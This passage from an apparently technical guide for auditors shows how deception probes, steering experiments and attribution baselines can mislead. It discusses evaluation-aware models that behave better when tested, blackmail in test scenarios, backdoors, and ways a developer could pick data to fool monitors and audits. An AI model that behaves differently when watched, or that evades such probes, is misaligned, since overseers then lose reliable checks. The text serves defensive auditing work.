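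This does not settle what the probe from Nguyen and colleagues detected, because Devbunova used a smaller model and different training data. It also does not show that balanced data produced a general detector of tests. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, which the balanced probe may partly have learned to recognise. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither of Devbunova's probes classed any of 920 prompts from them as tests. The later paper *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) includes controls for such artefacts.

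For deception probes, the obvious cue is the instruction to be honest or deceptive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected false answers from models playing characters such as a conspiracy theorist, and true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. The instructions at the start of each conversation therefore revealed which answers were false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained a probe on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. Its score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers placed both the true and false answers under the character's instructions. A probe from another group, trained on true and false replies to identical prompts, scored 0.906 before the change and 0.901 after it.

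Balancing one cue can leave others in place. That second probe scored 0.032, almost perfectly backwards, on a test in which the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. This suggests that the probe had largely learned to detect obedience to instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. Their new probe scored 0.976 with the shared instructions and 1.000 on the obedience test, though the perfect score is unsurprising because they had designed the training data with that test in mind. They also expect more cues to be found. On another model, an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for known cues almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with the shared instructions.

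When a probe scores high on supplied data, an auditor can list features that might accompany the label, such as length, format, topic, tone, role-play and the wording of instructions. For each feature, the auditor tests the probe on examples that have the feature without the property and examples that have the property without the feature (the two middle rows of the table). Sometimes the auditor can create these examples by rewriting prompts, but then has to record new activations.

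Building examples in matched pairs removes some cues that would otherwise reveal the label. In one pair from *Telling FIBS* (2026), a model receives a multiple-choice question with a hint, refers to the hint in its private reasoning and leaves it out of its visible answer. The hint points to the correct option in the honest case and to a wrong one, which the model then defends, in the deceptive case. In both cases, the answer to a follow-up question is "Yes", which is true in the honest case and a lie in the deceptive one. A probe cannot separate the cases by the presence of a hint, since both prompts contain one. But the multiple-choice answer is correct only in the honest case, so the probe could be detecting mistakes instead of deception. To check for this, an auditor would also want honest cases with wrong answers.

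Reading the examples that drive a probe's score can also suggest which cues to test. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* broke activations into components and had a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples for each component to judge whether that component captured deception in general. Keeping only the promising components closed 78% of the performance gap between a transferred probe and one fitted to the target data in an insider-trading test, but only 25% in a test of deliberate underperformance. The auditor still has to test the resulting probe on new data.

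### Choosing examples that are too easy

A dataset may cover the right situations and still contain only obvious cases. Suppose a probe detects 95% of blatant lies and 40% of subtle ones. It would detect 84% of the lies in a test set where four-fifths of them are blatant, but only 51% where four-fifths are subtle, even if both sets cover the same topics and every label is correct.

*Rift* (2026) reports a probe that transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history, with 12 facts in each subject. This is weak evidence of a general signal for deception, because every lie came from the same role-play template, which opened by proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Almost anything that could distinguish the template from a plain question would have scored well. *Rift* acknowledges this and suggests a stricter test on lies in a different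 format.

An auditor should be suspicious of scores close to 1, little difference between probing methods, and equally good results from almost every layer of the model. The auditor can try to separate the examples without the activations, for example with a keyword search or a simple classifier that reads only the prompt. If that method also scores close to 1, the auditor cannot use the dataset to show that looking inside the model added anything. The auditor can also ask people to rate how obvious each lie is and report the share of lies the probe catches at each level.

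Honest examples can also be too easy. Most test sets pair deceptive replies with plainly truthful ones, although people often say false things without deceiving anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on honest replies in which the model was openly sarcastic, played a game of giving wrong answers, or recited a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal. False-alarm rates on these tasks ranged from 87% to 100%, but stayed below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie for the user. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes, which seem to respond to falsehood, role-play or the topic of deception.

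A few such examples can greatly increase the number of false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 honest conversations contain sarcasm or recited lines. If the probe wrongly flags 90% of those 20 and 1% of the rest, it raises about 28 false alarms. An auditor whose test set had no sarcasm or recited lines would have expected 10. The auditor can detect this problem by adding honest conversations that resemble deception to the test set, preferably drawn from the model's real use.

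### Defining labels so that borderline cases disappear

Whoever labels the examples must also decide what counts as deception. Smith and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, and the text may not show either. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting on a learned reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard whom the president questions about a security breach. It falsely replied that everything was secure, which MASK's rule would label dishonest. But the reply also included stage directions describing the guard's posture and voice, as if the model were writing fiction.

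A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its own identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake, and someone who assumed that the model still held its original belief would have wrongly labelled it a lie.

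Dataset builders often deal with such cases by throwing them out. Suppose a collection has 100 clear lies, 100 clearly honest replies and 40 replies on which reasonable people disagree. A probe flags 90 of the lies, one of the honest replies and 12 of the doubtful ones. The same scores support three different reports:

| Treatment of the 40 doubtful replies | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
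| Discard them | 90 of 100 (90%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Count them as deceptive | 102 of 140 (73%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Count them as honest | 90 of 100 (90%) | 13 of 140 (9%) |

If the developer sends only the 200 clear examples, the auditor sees labels that everyone agrees on and can calculate only the first row.

Filtering the examples can favour one detection method over another. To be confident that their trained models were lying, Cooney and colleagues removed every reply whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. A detector that read this reasoning then did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and they acknowledge that the filter partly explains its success. The filter left no examples of a model lying without writing down what it believed. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers who take labels from written reasoning will count such silent deception as harmless.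 Auditors most need probes for this kind of deception because they can't find it by reading the reasoning.

Two careful studies can label similar material in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues asked a model to complete statements as a medieval farmer and labeled the replies honest, because the model was openly playing a part. The role-play probe flagged 96% of these replies, which the study counted as false alarms. Von Klinski and colleagues asked models to answer as a medieval physician and labeled the false answers lies, because a user would receive wrong information whatever the reason. Under that rule, many of the false alarms in the farmer study would have been correct detections. Both rules are defensible, but an auditor who receives only the labels cannot tell which rule the dataset builder used.

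Labels can also be wrong. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios whose creators reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. In 27 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out the fact that the model was supposed to be lying about. In one, a client asks the model to present a donation certificate to the tax authority, but the prompt never mentions that the client made no donation. Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in the multiple-choice questions used to test lying under pressure over possible harm. Some of Goyal and colleagues' probes did no better than guessing on this kind of lie. An AI model flagged 20% of the test's questions as having the wrong answer marked correct, and manual spot checks suggested a similarly high error rate. Wrong labels could lower the measured accuracy of even a good probe.

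A small detail in a labeling rule can substantially change the result. In another experiment by Gupta and colleagues, an AI judge rated replies from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values, and low scores counted as misaligned. Counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the share of replies labeled misaligned in one set from 26.87% to 42.00%.

The auditor should ask for the written labelling rule, the number of examples before and after filtering, and the discarded examples. If new annotators relabel the data, they should work from the unfiltered collection and be allowed to answer "unsure". If many answers are "unsure", the auditor can report the results with those cases counted each way, as in the table.

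### Feature dictionaries and labels from the developer

A developer may supply a finished sparse autoencoder instead of examples, perhaps with a written label for each entry in its dictionary. This can save an auditor the considerable cost of training one. But the developer has then already chosen both the text used to train the autoencoder and the text used to label its entries.

The text used to train a dictionary affects which entries it contains. Training reduces the average error in rebuilding activations, so patterns that are rare in the text have little influence. Suppose that leaving out an entry for some pattern adds an error of 10 to each passage containing that pattern. The average error rises by 0.001 if one passage in 10,000 contains the pattern, and by 0.1 if one in 100 does. A dictionary trained on encyclopedia articles could therefore have no entry for a model concealing something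 from a user, even if the model's activations represent it clearly. An auditor who searched the dictionary for "concealment" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

The text used to label the entries affects what they seem to mean, just as the choice of text made neuron 221 in BERT look like a detector of questions about songs. An entry labelled "fiction" might also respond to lies in other text, and an auditor who ignored the entry because of its label would miss this.

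The auditor needs to run the dictionary on its own text, including examples of the behaviour in question. If the reconstruction error is much higher there than on ordinary text, the dictionary probably lacks relevant entries. The auditor can also collect the passages that most activate the important entries and have someone label them without seeing the developer's labels. Both checks require either the model's activations or a way to submit new text and receive the results, so a list of labels alone is not enough.

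### Accident and manipulation

Most of these failures look like accidents. The two photograph collections contained different things, and benchmark questions look different from conversations because people write them for different purposes. Other researchers changed the data openly. Ramaswamy and colleagues and Bolukbasi and colleagues did so to see what would happen, while Devbunova, Gupta and colleagues, and von Klinski and colleagues built difficult examples to expose weak probes. Their experiments show that someone who understands a probe can choose data on which it fails. The same knowledge would help someone avoid those data. None of these researchers played a developer trying to mislead an auditor, and their experiments don't show how often developers do this or how often auditors would notice.

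The calculations a dishonest developer would need are not difficult. Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe trained on one dataset would do on another (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit) by comparing it with a probe trained on the other dataset. Their measure is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the two-coordinate example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, 0) have a correlation of 1 on the developer's data if we treat each group as identical to its average, so no test on those data could tell the good probe from the bad one. On the balanced data, their correlation is only 0.11.

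A developer could run this comparison on every candidate test set before choosing which to send. The developer could also shape the sample to pass the statistical tests an auditor is likely to use. An auditor with the same access can use the comparison to look for test sets where a probe is most likely to fail.

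## How the choice of baselines, controls and thresholds changes the result

Most findings about a model's internals are comparisons. Feature attribution compares an input with reference data, a threshold depends on the scores of harmless replies, and a steering experiment compares the effects of two interventions on the model. An auditor and a developer can therefore examine the same model, agree on every example and label, and still reach different findings because they chose different comparisons.

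### The baseline in feature attribution

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a high risk score, and an auditor wants to know how much the applicant's home district contributed. Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, gives the model the applicant's features one at a time. At each step, it fills in the remaining features with values from the baseline data and averages the model's outputs. A feature's attribution is the average change in output when that feature is added, across all possible orders.

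For a linear model with independent features, the result is a simple formula. The model's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Let μⱼ be the mean of feature j in the baseline data. Before the method reveals feature j, that feature contributes wⱼμⱼ to the expected output. Afterwards it contributes wⱼxⱼ. The other features contribute the same amount before and after, because they are independent of feature j. The change is therefore identical in every order, and so is the average:

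φⱼ = wⱼxⱼ − wⱼμⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

Let x = 1 mean that the applicant lives in the district, and let its weight be w = 2. Suppose the baseline is everyone who applied. If 20% of them live in the district, the attribution is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. If the baseline is instead only the applicants whom the lender rejected, and 90% of them live there, the attribution is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Both results are correct, but the first explains why this applicant scored higher than the average applicant, and the second explains why they scored higher than the average rejected applicant.

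The applicant would score 2 points lower if they lived outside the district, whichever baseline the auditor used, but a reader who sees only the 0.2 might conclude that the district hardly matters. The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score in the baseline data, and that average already includes the district's other 1.8 points (2 × 0.9). A developer that supplies the baseline could shrink the attribution by including more people from the district.

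An auditor who can query the model can check this by changing only an applicant's district and recording how the score changes. In a nonlinear model, that change may depend on the applicant's other features, so the auditor should repeat the test on many applicants.

### The harmless examples that set a threshold

In the example audit, the threshold came from 1,000 ordinary conversations. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 on ordinary conversations and 2.5 on deceptive replies. If the auditor allows a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33, because 1% of ordinary conversations score above that. About 57% of deceptive replies also score above it.

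Suppose the developer instead supplies a harmless set of conversations in which the model openly plays a character. The probe responds partly to acting, so these conversations' scores follow N(1, 1). To keep false alarms at 1%, the auditor has to raise the threshold to 3.33, and the catch rate falls to about 20%, even though the probe and the deceptive replies have not changed.

The table below adds two mixtures of ordinary and role-play conversations. In each row, 1% of the harmless set scores above the threshold.

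| Share of role-play in the harmless set | Threshold | Deceptive replies caught | False alarms on ordinary conversations | False alarms on role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 57% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 51% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 20% | 2.77 | 39% | 0.3% | 4% |
| All | 3.33 | 20% | 0.04% | 1% |

The role-play set is a legitimate choice if the probe will monitor a service for interactive fiction, where nearly every conversation involves a character and false alarms on ordinary conversations hardly matter. It is also legitimate if the purpose of the audit is to test whether the probe can distinguish deception from acting. It is a poor choice for a coding assistant that rarely plays a character, because the high threshold would make the probe miss deception to prevent false alarms that would seldom occur. The auditor also has to confirm that the role-play is harmless, since researchers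 disagree about whether a false answer given in character is a lie.

For most products, the harmless set should match the mix of conversations the probe will be used on. The developer usually knows this mix, but the auditor does not. If the developer won't share usage figures, the auditor can report the catch rate for several plausible shares of role-play, as in the table.

AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but it still depends on which harmless conversations are used. With these distributions, it is about 0.96 against ordinary conversations and 0.86 against role-play. A small harmless set also makes the false-alarm rate uncertain. If an auditor has only 100 harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that one scores above it, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%.

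### The replacement in activation patching

The result of activation patching depends on which activation the auditor copies in. Suppose a model is instructed to hide a product's fault and tells a customer that the product is fine. The auditor wants to find the parts of the model that carry the instruction.

Patching is most informative when the replacement activations come from a prompt that is identical except that it lacks the instruction. If they come from a question about the weather, almost everything differs between the two prompts, so parts of the model that represent products or customers may look important too. If they come from a prompt that rephrases the instruction, patching may change nothing, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that no part of the model carries the instruction.

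Ablation tests a part of the model by removing its contribution, but the auditor has to choose a baseline value to put in its place. As in the lending example, the measured effect is the actual value minus the baseline. Suppose one part adds 6 points to the model's preference for the lie over the truth. Setting its output to zero lowers the preference by 6. Replacing the output with its average over role-play prompts, say 5, lowers the preference by only 1. Using its average over plain factual questions, say 1, lowers the preference by 5.

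In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words and swapping those words for similar ones. The two methods could lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model mattered. Zhang and Nanda generally preferred swapping words, because noise can put a model into internal states that real text would not produce.

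The measure of the effect can also change the result. A model scores each possible next word and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two candidate words, if patching cuts the right word's lead in score from 8 points to 5, its probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%. If patching cuts the lead from 2 points to −1, the probability falls from 88% to 27%. Patching removes three points in both cases, but an auditor who looked only at probabilities would call the first effect negligible.

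Miller, Chughtai and Saunders studied a related test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). Researchers sometimes claim that a small set of a model's parts, called a circuit, performs a task. To check, they ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the model still behaves the same way. Miller and colleagues found that the scores depended heavily on details of the ablation, such as whether researchers removed whole parts or only the connections between them, and concluded that the scores reflected these choices as well as the circuit.

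If a developer says it has located the parts of a model responsible for deception, the auditor needs the replacement prompts, ablation values and measure of effect that the developer used. With one reasonable alternative to each, there are eight combinations, and running them all shows whether the method keeps identifying the same parts.

### Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6

In its review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR did not say who chose the prompts or comparisons for Anthropic's interpretability work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the prompts and comparisons for one experiment. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 behaved well in safety tests only because it recognised them, so the company tried to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and reran the tests.

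Anthropic built its steering vectors from pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not. It used four:

- an average over many pairs of instructions from an earlier paper, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*;
- the same instructions followed by a generic user message, with activations recorded at the last token;
- a contrast between an AI that is "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one that is simply having a conversation;
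- a contrast between a fictional scenario and a real one.

The controls, which Anthropic calls "random" vectors, were not random noise. They came from pairs of similarly built sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic steered the model at every layer with a strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1.0 matches the average size of the activations in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength at which garbled or otherwise odd output remained negligible.

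In automated audits, in which another AI model probes for bad behaviour, the vector contrasting testing with conversation had substantially larger effects than the other three vectors and the controls. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of the unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of another earlier model, Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model.

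Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. In that case, it would also do this in real use, and the steering removed a useful defence. The controls don't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the intended vector will have a larger effect than an unrelated one.

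In other tests, including scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail or sabotage research, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero whichever steering vector Anthropic used. This is reassuring only if steering made the model less aware of the test. To check, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words, on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each blackmail transcript. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness of the test and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, though the latter remained fairly high.

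That rate also depends on a threshold. Anthropic counted the model as aware in a transcript if the oracle's description of any of the 50 tokens suggested a test. If an oracle wrongly reported awareness on 2% of tokens and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of transcripts in which the model was not aware of being tested. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower this figure. An auditor could measure how often the rule wrongly flags transcripts by applying it to ordinary conversations.

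METR recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the model. Few outsiders could have repeated the steering experiment, because the model's weights are private.

### The replication on GLM-5

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a model with public weights. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post, the team used the same contrast pairs as Anthropic and also steered at every layer. The team tested the model on a blackmail scenario and used two capability benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for using software tools, to check that steering had not badly damaged the model.

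The team also tested many control vectors from unrelated sentence pairs. In one pair, a woman places a book on the bottom shelf in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other. According to Smith, the vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vector from the earlier paper's instructions, which the team had expected to suppress awareness of the test. Pushing the model towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. When the team pushed it towards "top shelf", the model often said it was in a test and did not commit blackmail. The summary gives no rates or numbers of runs, so it is unclear how close the two effects were.

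A control vector's direction matters as well as its content. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model commits blackmail in 20% of unsteered runs and 45% of runs with the intended vector. If the control is the book vector pointing towards "bottom shelf" and it also produces 45%, the intended vector appears to have no special effect. The intended vector looks powerful if the control points towards "top shelf" instead and produces 0%. The book sentences give no reason to prefer either direction, so an auditor should run both.

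Averaging the controls can hide the fact that they aren't neutral. If one control raises the blackmail rate by 25 percentage points and another lowers it by 25, their average effect is zero. The auditor should report each control separately.

Smith also reports that the effects did not always grow steadily with the strength of steering. Some vectors made the model less likely to mention tests and also less likely to misbehave when it didn't mention them. If steering had only uncovered bad behaviour that the model hides in tests, removing its suspicion that it was being tested should have made misbehaviour more likely.

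The replication does not overturn Anthropic's result. Anthropic used a different model, and the controls in its experiments had smaller effects than the vector that stood out. The institute's team thought Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real tendency to behave better in tests, but wanted more work before relying on them. An auditor should measure the effects of controls on the model under audit, because sentence pairs that are neutral on one model may not be neutral on another.

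The team had some early success with another kind of vector, which aims to change what the model thinks a test is for rather than whether it thinks it is being tested. A separate experiment, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, used a vector built from 270 contrast pairs. Both sides of each pair described an evaluation of the model's work, one by an automated grader and the other by a human. Steering towards the automated grader made the model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and steering towards the human made it less so. A steering vector can therefore make behaviour worse without convincing the model that it isn't being tested.

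In that experiment's blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement when the vector pointed towards the automated grader. An auditor who had run only that scenario would have missed the harmful effect.

### Choosing controls for steering

The easiest control is random noise. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models notice steering, used 50 random vectors per model, each scaled to the same length as the vectors under test. But noise can be a very weak control. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength moved the judges' score by only about 0.007, though this check covered just six conditions with one random seed. A vector that beats noise might therefore still do no better than an unrelated sentence used as a control.

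Even a weak control can show that a method failed. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Steering along a probe's direction worked no better than steering in random directions. Steering along a direction built from the trigger worked better, but this requires knowing the trigger, which the developer might know but an outside user would not.

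*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a more demanding control, a vector for a competing target. Suppose a vector for one ethical framework raises the model's score for using that framework by 8 points. This is weaker evidence of a framework-specific effect if the vector for a rival framework raises the same score by 7. However, the rival vector isn't a neutral baseline. If it lowered the score by 3 points, the gap between the two vectors would be 11 points, but only 8 would come from the intended vector. The auditor should therefore also report the unsteered score.

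The auditor can also use the same vector with a different question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added vectors for particular concepts to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Because the vectors might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, the researchers also tested them with unrelated questions to which Claude Opus 4.1 normally answers no. They found no increase in yes answers.

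Testing a steering vector on examples with a different correct answer can show that it has captured the wrong thing. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that had to decide whether one statement contradicted another or followed from it. On contradictory pairs, the models succeeded when they answered "contradiction" and usually failed by answering "entailment", so a vector built from the difference between successes and failures largely captured a preference for "contradiction". Tested only on contradictory pairs, the vector could seem to improve reasoning. On pairs where "entailment" was correct, one version of the vector cut accuracy to 44.2%.

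A positive control is a case where the method should work. In the paper that supplied Anthropic's instructions, researchers trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model behave during tests as it did in ordinary use. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, they knew what successful steering should reveal. If a method fails on such a model, its failure to find hidden behaviour in other models is weak evidence that there is none.

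Donnelly and colleagues planted a behaviour in a model, which prints a marker when it takes a prompt for a test, and used it to compare the wordings of an added instruction. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment (real use) had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model that is in real use. Comparing a test with deployment is therefore different from comparing a test with no test, and an auditor should not substitute one comparison for the other after seeing the results. Steering vectors also worked less well than written instructions on this model.

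The number of controls matters as much as their type. If the intended vector is really no different from the k controls, it will still have the largest effect with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 17% for five controls and 5% for 19. If the auditor tries four such intended vectors and reports the best, the probability that one of them beats every control is 4/(k + 4), which is 44% for five controls. The auditor would need 76 controls to reduce it to 5%. This calculation uses only the ranking, so it understates the evidence from a vector whose effect is far larger than any control's.

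Controls should also have the same strength as the vector under test, because a vector's meaning can change with its strength. A control that has no effect at one strength may have a large effect at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

### Comparisons to fix before seeing the results

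An auditor can prevent much of this flexibility by writing down the comparisons before running the main analysis. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) did this for steering strengths by registering the full range in advance for one model. None of the 1,120 replies in that range was empty or repetitive, so broken output did not explain the effects. The auditor's plan should cover at least the following:

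- **Attribution:** the population that the baseline represents, the rule for drawing a sample from it and at least one alternative baseline. "Everyone who applied in 2026" is a usable rule, while "a representative sample from the developer" is not.
- **Thresholds:** the acceptable false-alarm rate, the types of harmless conversation and the share of each. The plan should say which deceptive replies the auditor will keep out of sight until the threshold is final.
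- **Patching:** the rule for building replacement prompts, the value that replaces an ablated activation and the measure of effect.
- **Steering:** the contrast pairs, layers, strengths and test scenarios, the number and type of controls, and the result that would count as a difference from them. Each control should run in both directions.
- **Comparisons between vectors:** how similar two vectors for the same property are when the auditor builds them from different examples. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, vectors for hiding harmless and harmful instructions were as similar as this limit allowed in two Qwen models, so there was effectively one direction. In another model, MiniMax-M2.5, the two were very similar but reliably distinguishable.
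- **Side effects:** the other behaviours that the auditor will measure. *SteeringControl* (2025) offers 17 datasets for this purpose and cites earlier evidence that steering a model's refusals can make it less factual. The auditor should also read some of the steered replies, since Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers.

Some choices depend on the model and need a pilot run. For example, nobody can know in advance what strength will garble a new model's replies. The auditor can set the strength by checking output quality on a few practice prompts, without looking at the behaviour under study, and then keep it fixed. If the auditor later has a good reason to change a comparison, the report can give both results and state which one was originally planned.

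The auditor should give a dated copy of the plan to whoever commissioned the audit. The developer may need parts of it to arrange access, but it does not need the list of controls or harmless conversations before it hands over its data. A developer that knew them could choose data to suit the comparison.

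## Testing a supplied dataset for biased selection

A developer can choose a sample that makes the model look better even if the auditor keeps its planned comparisons secret. Biased sampling means selecting examples so that a finding changes while the sample still looks representative. To check for it, the auditor can test whether the supplied sample differs from other examples from the same population by more than chance would explain.

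Most evidence on how well these tests work comes from research on fairwashing, which means making an unfair model look fair in an audit. In these experiments, researchers act as a dishonest company and measure how often an auditor would notice the deception.

### What a comparison with a reference sample measures

The auditor needs a reference sample, a second set of examples that the developer did not select. A distribution test calculates the probability that two random samples from the same population would differ by at least as much as the supplied and reference samples do. If that probability is below 5%, the auditor usually treats the supplied sample as suspect. The test's power is the probability that it flags a biased sample.

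The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for comparing the two sets on a single number, such as transcript length. For every possible length, it calculates the share of each set that is no longer than that, then reports the largest gap between the two shares. With 100 examples in each set, the gap has to exceed about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and with 1,000 in each, about 6 points. A large reference sample cannot fully make up for a small supplied one. With 10,000 reference examples and 100 supplied ones, the gap still has to exceed about 14 points.

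Power also depends on which features the auditor compares. A test that compares length won't detect that some kinds of lie are missing unless those lies differ in length from the rest. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an unbiased sample has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Correcting for this requires a stricter threshold for each test, so the auditor needs more data to detect the same bias.

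Some tests compare many features at once. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the smallest average distance the examples in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Computing it requires a sensible measure of how far apart two examples are, which is easier to define for incomes than for conversations.

The source of the reference set matters as much as its size. If the developer supplied both the reference set and the dataset being tested, it could have selected both with the same bias, and they would match.

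### Samples that make an unfair model look fair

In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) asked whether a company could publish a sample of its decisions that hides discrimination and also passes a distribution test. In their simplest experiment, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a lender approves applicants from one group if their income is above 0.3 but applicants from the other group only if it is above 0.5. The lender therefore approves 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. It publishes 200 of its 1,000 records.

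The crude method is to pick records at random within each combination of group and decision until both groups show 60% approval. This removes the gap but distorts the income distribution, which an auditor might notice. Fukuchi and colleagues instead chose records that gave the desired approval rates while minimizing the sample's Wasserstein distance from the full data. In this example, that means replacing applicants just above an income cutoff with applicants just below it, or the reverse.

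The auditor in the experiment had 200 independent records of applicants' incomes and groups, but not the lender's decisions on them. Over 100 repetitions, the published samples showed an approval gap of less than 10 points, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests flagged them about 5% of the time, the rate expected for honest samples. The auditor had an unrealistic advantage in knowing that income was the only other feature that mattered. Fukuchi and colleagues had found that tests on many features at once had very little power.

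The sample sizes explain much of this result. Lowering the first group's approval rate from 70% to 60% raises the share of its applicants with incomes below 0.3 by 10 points, from 30% to 40%. Each set contained about 100 applicants from that group, so the lender would fail the test only if the gap reached about 19 points. With 1,000 applicants, a gap of 6 points would have been enough, and the test would usually have caught the lender.

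More data would not help as much if the decisions were partly random. In a second version, the lender approved applicants with a probability that rose with income, so two applicants with the same income could receive different decisions. The lender could publish whichever record it needed without changing the distribution of incomes. This let it publish almost any approval rate between 25% and 95% for both groups without raising suspicion, whereas only 60% had avoided suspicion before.

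### Hiding a feature's influence

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to SHAP, a widely used tool for Shapley attribution. In the scenario, an auditor already knows that a model gives two groups different scores. The company says acceptable features explain the difference, and the auditor uses SHAP to check how much comes from a sensitive feature such as race. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a few hundred records. It samples one group's records honestly but chooses which of the other group's records to supply as the baseline.

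The company gives each possible baseline record j a weight ωⱼ, its probability of entering the sample. It chooses the weights to minimise

Σ ωⱼaⱼ + λW

Here aⱼ is the attribution that the sensitive feature would receive if record j were the only baseline, with signs set so that the honest total is positive. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's scores on the honest and weighted baselines. A large λ keeps the sample close to the true distribution, while a small one lowers the attribution further.

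Suppose the model scores every record 0.6, but half the records would give an attribution of 0.3 and half would give 0.1. A representative baseline gives 0.2. If the company sends only the records that give 0.1, the attribution falls to 0.1 while W stays at zero, so no test of the scores could detect the change. This manipulation is possible only if the effect of the sensitive feature depends on other features. In a purely additive model, every record from the same group would give the same attribution, so the company would gain nothing by choosing among them.

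Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks and tree-based models, using 200 records from each group. The four datasets covered reoffending in Florida, incomes in the US census, a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign and crime rates in US communities. The median attack cut the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on the reoffending and marketing data and by about 50% on the other two. The auditor compared the supplied records' scores with those of the whole population, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a test of the average, but consistently failed to detect the selection.

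The experiment's design partly explains that failure. The company knew which tests the auditor would run, ran them itself 100 times for each value of λ, and discarded weights that the tests caught too often. The tests also examined only the model's scores, because the auditor did not have the population's other features, and the population's scores came from the company. The experiment shows that these tests are inadequate, but comparing the records' other features might have caught some of the attacks. The auditor could also query the model freely, so it could have tested the effect of changing only the sensitive feature, as in the earlier lending example.

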